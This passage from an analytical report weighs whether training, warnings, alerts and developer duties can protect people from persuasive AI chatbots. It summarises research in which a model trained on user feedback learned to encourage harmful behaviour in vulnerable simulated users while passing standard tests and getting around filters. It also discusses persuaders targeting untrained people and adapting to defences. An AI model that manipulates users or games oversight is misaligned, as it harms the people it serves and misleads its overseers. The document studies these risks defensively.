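The model also assumes that people who use the habit are as easy to persuade as everyone else. If they are mostly people who already distrust chatbots, as some of the research on checking suggests, training protects those who need it least and the true figure is below 5%. But people who have had lessons may pass them on, as students in Bihar seem to have done with their parents.

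### Who has received training

The 39% figure comes from a survey of Americans aged 13 to 18, cited in DIG's *College students are bombarded by misinformation*. DIG publishes Civic Online Reasoning, the curriculum that the Stanford researchers developed. The instruction these teenagers reported could have been one lesson or a whole course.

*The Potential for Media Literacy to Combat Misinformation* (Anstead, Edwards and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 survey of 11 European countries in which only 9% of people aged 16 to 70 had been trained to use online tools against misinformation. A 2020 report found that American schools taught media literacy unevenly, partly because state laws rarely require it.

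Lack of demand doesn't seem to be the main obstacle, since 58% of the Europeans were interested in such training. Providing it need not take much time or effort either. Georgia State University added six online modules, 150 minutes in all, to a government course that more than 4,000 students take each year, without changing the teaching. DIG reports that the scores of 3,488 students rose by 18% between the start and end of the semester, though some of that gain may have come from the rest of the course or from taking the test twice.

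A university can therefore raise *c* easily among its own students. Reaching a 50-year-old who left school before social media existed is much harder. Even universal teaching would remove only about 12% of AI's influence if half the people forgot the habit and the rest used it half the time.

### A percentage or a fixed number of points

In the model, protection removes the same percentage of the influence however strong the persuader is. It might instead remove a fixed number of points. Orchinik and Rand's results are consistent with both possibilities, because they estimated the effect of warnings as 48.1% in one analysis and as 2.06 points in another. If AI becomes twice as persuasive, protection would remove twice as many points in the first case but the same number in the second.

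| | Attitude change today | If AI becomes twice as persuasive |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 8.42 | 16.84 |
| Warning removes 48.1% | 4.4 | 8.7 |
| Warning removes 2.06 points | 6.4 | 14.8 |

Under the percentage rule, a persuader would need to be about 1.9 times as strong as today's AI (1 ÷ (1 − 0.481)) to move warned people as far as today's AI moves unwarned people. Under the fixed rule, it would need to be only about 1.24 times as strong ((8.42 + 2.06) ÷ 8.42).

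Such a persuader would leave people as exposed as they were before anyone warned them. The warning would still be worth giving, and under the percentage rule it would save about 8 points instead of 4.

Most of the gap between 8.7 and 14.8 points comes from the starting estimates rather than the choice of rule. A cut of 2.06 points is about 24% of 8.42, and removing 24% of the stronger persuader's effect would leave 12.7 points. The starting estimates account for the difference between 12.7 and 8.7, which is 4 of the 6 points separating the two results. It is therefore more important to find out how much a warning removes today than which rule it follows.

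The existing evidence weakly suggests that warnings reduce persuasion by a percentage rather than by a fixed number of points. Orchinik and Rand found no significant variation in the percentage reduction across 32 combinations of warning, topic and persuasion strategy (*p* = .97), but the individual estimates were so imprecise that the test could have missed large differences. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested a card containing the chatbot's instructions on a more persuasive AI, and it cut attitude change from 12.6 points to 6.3. A fixed cut of 2 points would have left 10.6. However, the card also revealed much more than the general warning did, which may explain some of the larger reduction.

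The answer may depend on the kind of protection. If a warning makes the resident give every claim a little less weight, a chatbot that makes more claims will lose more influence. If she instead looks up three claims and disregards only the false ones, checking may reduce the chatbot's influence by about the same amount whether it makes 12 claims or 37, unless one false claim makes her distrust the rest.

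Researchers could test this by varying the persuader's strength and the warning in the same experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues already have a weaker version of the same AI, limited to human length and speed, which moved people about 9.7 points instead of 13.9. A warning that removed 48% of the persuasive effect would take 6.7 points from the stronger version and 4.7 from the weaker one, while a warning that removed a fixed number of points would reduce both equally. Detecting a difference of 2 points would require a large sample.

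### The pessimistic argument

The case that training cannot keep up with AI has four premises:

1. AI systems become more persuasive faster than people acquire habits.
2. They can adapt to defences that they know about.
3. They can seek out people who have no defences.
4. They can build trust over months and then use it.

If all four premises are true, lessons will protect fewer and fewer people against a persuader that keeps getting better. But the evidence supports some of the premises much better than others.

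The claim about speed is the strongest. Chen and colleagues found that frontier models from 2025 were more persuasive than campaign adverts, whereas the older models they had tested were about as persuasive as adverts. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* estimated that an AI combining the most persuasive model, instructions, training and use of personal information would move people 15.9 points, 1.7 times the average of 9.4, and would move those who initially disagreed 26.5 points. The increase from 9.4 to 15.9 points would more than offset a warning that reduces persuasion by 2 points, but not one that reduces it by 48%.

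A small improvement in an AI system's persuasive ability would cancel the protection from ordinary lessons. A 5% reduction in a persuasive effect of 8.42 points is about 0.4 points, and an update to GPT-4o added more than eight times that amount in under eight months. A school system may take longer than that to approve a new course.

People do not quickly learn to argue as well as AI either. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, elite debaters made 54% more checkable claims after coaching, but their persuasiveness rose by only about 1 point, which could be chance. They were coached to argue rather than to resist persuasion, so the result doesn't show that coaching people to resist would also fail.

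### Whether persuaders can get around defences

A persuader that expects its claims to be checked can switch to using only true claims that favor its case. This makes it less persuasive, since an AI that kept to accurate claims lost about a third of its effect when arguing for conspiracy theories. Checkers can therefore reduce an AI's influence without catching it in a lie, if its operator fears being caught, but operators have little reason to fear this while checking is rare.

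Leaving out factual claims may weaken persuasion much less when the aim is to change what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* found that all eight strategies tested got more people to sign a petition. Supplying information about the issue was the most effective way to change attitudes but the least effective way to get signatures, although it still raised signing by 16.2 percentage points. A campaign that wants the resident's signature on a zoning petition could drop most of its factual claims and leave her with almost nothing to check.

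Williams, Carroll and colleagues showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) that a model can learn to get around a defence without being told to. They repeatedly trained a small Llama model to earn a thumbs-up from simulated users. Some users wanted encouragement for harmful behaviour such as drug abuse, and the model learned to give it. Using a second model to remove problematic conversations from the training data helped in some settings, but in others the Llama model learned subtler manipulation.

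The same experiments give the best evidence that AI can seek out unprotected people. In one version, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and gave them that encouragement, while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no deterioration, so a developer relying on them could have missed the problem.

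These users were simulated, and their descriptions contained strong hints, such as that a person was gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. Real people reveal these traits less clearly. The chatbot was also trained to please its users rather than to change their political views. The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce targeting, but it doesn't show how well a chatbot would recognise someone who has never been taught to check sources.

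Some signs of resistance might be visible in a conversation. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, people who enjoy effortful thinking were best at resisting persuasion, and flattery was the tactic most associated with successful persuasion. An AI could try flattery on everyone and keep using it on the people it worked on.

At present, a persuader would gain little from targeting untrained people, because almost everyone is untrained. With the model's starting values, choosing only unprotected conversations would raise the persuader's average effect by about 5%. If protection operated in 90% of conversations, the average effect would fall to 57% of *P*, and a persuader who could find the other 10% would be about 1.8 times as effective there as on average. Successful training would therefore make targeting more attractive and concentrate the remaining harm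 among the people it had missed.

### Whether trust builds up over months

The evidence for this premise is weak. In the field experiment by Velez and colleagues, trust in the chatbot rose only slightly in the four weeks before the hidden persuasion began, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. Over the next eight weeks, seven weekly surveys showed no detectable effect on opinions and no clear sign that one was building. The final effect was larger among people who had trusted the chatbot (0.060 standard deviations, versus 0.021), but chance could easily explain this difference (*p* = .38).

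A smaller experiment within the same study gave the chatbot a better chance to persuade people. In the third week, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with it, and instructed some people's chatbots to present social media favourably. Opinions shifted by 0.168 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later. The initial effect was clear, but only about half the 0.36 from a single open conversation about a basic income with an unfamiliar chatbot. The comparison is rough because the topics and instructions differed, but it gives no reason to think that familiarity makes an AI far more persuasive.

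Trust in an AI may grow little over time because it starts high. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* found that people relied heavily on the AI from the first conversations and became more cautious only when they saw evidence of errors. In an experiment comparing AI and human advisers, participants followed the AI 83% of the time and the humans 65%. The resident may be about as vulnerable in her first week with a chatbot as in her tenth.

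None of these experiments lasted long enough to rule out trust that builds over a year, or through personal advice rather than everyday tasks. *Tailored to you* (2026) had 992 people ask a model for advice every day for five days. Personalised versions, including one that remembered earlier conversations, changed how people sought advice and shared information, but five days is too short to show where those changes lead.

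### Diminishing returns to persuasive ability

Optimists reply that a large gap in ability need not produce a large gap in influence, because persuasion may have a ceiling. In chess, a program that already wins every game against humans can keep improving, but it can't beat them more often.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, supported this view with an experiment in which 25,982 people read messages written by 24 models of very different sizes. Persuasiveness rose with the logarithm of model size, so each equal gain required multiplying the size by the same factor, and the best models were barely more persuasive than ones a tenth as large. Larger models seemed to be more persuasive because they were better at staying coherent and on topic, which leaves little to gain from size once a model always does so.

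Later evidence from conversations is less reassuring, although it has the same logarithmic shape. If ten times the computation adds 1.59 points, a persuader that relied on computation alone would need

7.8 ÷ 1.59 ≈ 4.9 tenfold increases, or roughly 80,000 times as much

to cancel a warning that removes 48% of an 8.42-point effect. To cancel the 5% reduction from lessons, it would need only about 1.8 times as much. Diminishing returns could thus protect people who have a strong defence for a long time, but they hardly help people who have a weak one.

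Developers have other ways to make a model persuasive, as the GPT-4o update shows. Those methods may also have limits, since the second round of persuasion training by Dalmiere and colleagues added almost nothing. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no significant difference in persuasiveness between GPT-3, GPT-4 and Claude 3 models, but it had only three to five results for each group, and all these models are now old.

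A more basic limit may be how much people can read. Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasion rose with the logarithm of the number of checkable claims. Going from the slowed AI's 12 claims to the full-speed AI's 37 added 4.2 points. If that pattern continued, another 4.2 points would require

37 × (37 ÷ 12) ≈ 114 claims

The full-speed AI wrote about 1,900 words per conversation, so at the same density these 114 claims would take nearly 6,000 words. Few people would read that much about zoning in one sitting. But this assumes that future models will persuade in the same way as current ones, only with more material, rather than by picking out the few claims that would change the resident's mind.

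Diminishing returns are therefore plausible as messages get longer and models get larger, but nobody has found the limit of persuasion. The estimate of 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed shows that any limit is high enough to matter.

### Refusing, waiting and checking

The resident can lose every exchange with the chatbot and still keep her opinion. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 48% of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders. About half of the opponents who talked to the AI still did not switch sides.

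Refusal shuts out good arguments too, so a more sensible rule would be to delay any decision that follows from a persuasive conversation. The effect of a chat with GPT-4o faded fast enough that someone who waited a month before voting or signing would escape around 60% of the initial effect. Waiting removes more of the effect than a warning does, and it takes no skill. But it also weakens the effect of good arguments, and it fails if the decision can't wait or the person is exposed to the chatbot's arguments again.

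*Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) reports experiments in which AI models argued with each other. Making the persuading model larger brought diminishing returns in persuasiveness, and the size of the listening model mattered far more. This is weak support for the idea that better listeners can withstand much better persuaders, because people are not language models and medium-sized listening models were the easiest to persuade.

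Checking a claim can also be easier than arguing for it, just as anyone can check a finished sudoku in a minute even if solving it took an hour. In a debate about housing, a reader can quickly check the date of a reform or the wording of a study's conclusion. Checking whether the reform lowered rents is harder because it requires much of the same research as making a good argument about it.

The advantage of checking also disappears if people don't check. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* found little sign that an AI was more persuasive when it argued for the truth, except when people were already very confident in their answer. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. This is another reason for the resident to look up two or three claims even if none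 seems wrong.

### An AI on the user's side

The most promising way to offset the capability gap is for users to have a capable AI too. If models get better at persuading, they may also get better at spotting persuasion, so a user's assistant, unlike a human habit, could improve as fast as the persuader.

*AI Watchdog* is an early test of this idea. A separate model monitored the conversation as it happened, and an animated dog alerted the user when the model detected a manipulative tactic, such as flattery or favouring a brand. In the study, 150 people in five groups planned a trip and prepared a work presentation with an AI that used these tactics. Without alerts, people chose the option the AI was promoting 71.7% of the time. With alerts during the conversation, they chose it 53.7% of the time, a relative reduction of 25%.

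Neither briefing people on the tactics beforehand nor showing them alerts that required a written response significantly reduced how often they followed the AI. The rate with those alerts was 63.0%. With about 30 people in each group, the study could have missed moderate benefits, and it can't establish that short alerts work better than demanding ones.

The alerts worked, but they didn't make people noticeably better at recognising manipulation. Participants could flag suspicious messages themselves, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one. When the AI used flattery, they flagged it 4% of the time and followed its suggestion 77% of the time. An alert may therefore change a decision in the moment without teaching people anything that would help them once it is switched off.

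The tool looked for specific tactics, so it would probably miss three accurate examples chosen from ten cities. The resident's own assistant could search for the other seven cities, but only if she asked or it did so automatically. She would also have to trust whoever made it. A campaign with a large budget may use a newer model than her free assistant does, and the gap between them would then depend on what each can afford.

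### Protection that requires less of users

A lesson works only after all the steps in the model. Other measures skip some of them.

| Measure | What the user must do | Influence removed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lessons, with the starting values | Attend, remember and use them | 5% | Illustrative model |
| Warning just before the conversation | Read it | 24% to 48% | Orchinik and Rand |
| Alerts during the conversation | Notice them | 25% of choices steered by the AI | *AI Watchdog* |
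| AI limited to human length and speed | Nothing | 30% | Hackenburg and colleagues |

The experiments measured different things, and the results for warnings and alerts come from people seeing them for the first time. If half of users came to ignore a warning that removes 48%, it would remove 24% overall. That is still about five times as much as the lessons do, because everyone would see the warning without having to remember it.

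A chatbot could also verify its own claims before showing them or link each one to a source. These built-in checks would save the resident most of the 25 minutes that checking a long conversation might take. But an operator who wants to mislead her can leave them out, unless the company that supplies the model or the law prevents it.

Duties on developers reduce *P*, and so protect even people who have never been taught to verify claims. Developers could be required to slow an AI to human speed, although this would also make useful answers shorter and slower, or to make it refuse certain requests. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, asked recent models to persuade people on subjects such as radicalisation and child sexual abuse. GPT and Claude models almost never complied, but Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request.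 Developers can evidently prevent most of this behaviour, but not all of them have done so voluntarily.

Having AI models refuse political requests is a poor safeguard in ordinary politics because it would also block legitimate advocates, such as campaigns that have a right to argue for denser housing. Independent audits are better suited to this problem. Velez and colleagues suggest sending a chatbot the same questions repeatedly to detect when its answers become more political. Auditors would have more chances to notice if a company steered users across many topics.

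A duty to test models would require better tests than most studies have used. Akbulut and colleagues point out that earlier experiments mostly covered public policy with British and American participants, measured beliefs rather than behaviour, and did not record how often models used manipulative tactics. A model could pass such a test and still be good at getting people to sign or pay for something.

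Duties imposed on large companies don't cover everyone who can run a persuasive AI system. A small open model with extra training was about as persuasive as a 2024 frontier model. Its operator can remove any safeguard, and an operator running a scam will not submit to an audit.

### Who should be responsible

This gap is the best reason to keep teaching people. They can use their training against persuaders that no regulator can find, and against human ones. Komissarov recommends training alongside technical fixes because he thinks it develops abilities that people keep whatever system they use, but he has not tested this.

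Training can also add to the effect of other measures. If developers cut influence by 30% and training removed 5% of the rest, an 8.42-point effect would fall to 5.6. Knowledge may also help people act on notices. Anstead and colleagues describe an experiment with 2,042 Germans in which warnings on false Facebook posts worked best when they explained their purpose. A person who has already learned why a chatbot might be slanted may need less explanation.

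The opposing argument is that training gives companies an excuse. Anstead and colleagues note that technology companies have lobbied against rules that would hurt their business, that X relaxed its measures against misinformation, and that Meta announced in January 2025 that it would close its independent fact-checking service. A company that funds lessons while removing its own safeguards moves the work of spotting misinformation to its users and makes it easier to blame those who are misled, many of whom never had the lessons.

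Finding a chatbot's bias takes users far more work than it takes the operator. If a million people each spent 25 minutes checking a conversation with the same slanted chatbot, they would spend more than 400,000 hours in total looking for a bias that the operator could find by reading the chatbot's instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that if audiences can't screen out false claims, accuracy will depend mainly on the people who build and deploy the AI.

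*I know very well, but all the same…*, a November 2026 essay from the Dutch research centre 4TU.Ethics, argues that AI literacy fails against harmful attachment because the problem is often what people want rather than what they know. It recalls the secretary of Joseph Weizenbaum, who built the therapist program ELIZA in the 1960s. She knew ELIZA was only a program, but soon asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. The essay is about attachment, and a question about zoning involves less of it, but a resident who enjoys her chatbot's company may have a similar reason not to check what it tells her.

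The objection about responsibility is a good argument against relying on training but a weak one against offering it, because schools can teach people to check claims while the law requires operators to disclose what they have told a chatbot to promote. Who should do what depends largely on who has the necessary information. Only the operator knows the hidden instruction, and only the developer can test a model on thousands of people before release. The resident knows that she is about to sign a petition because of a conversation she had that morning, and she can decide to wait.
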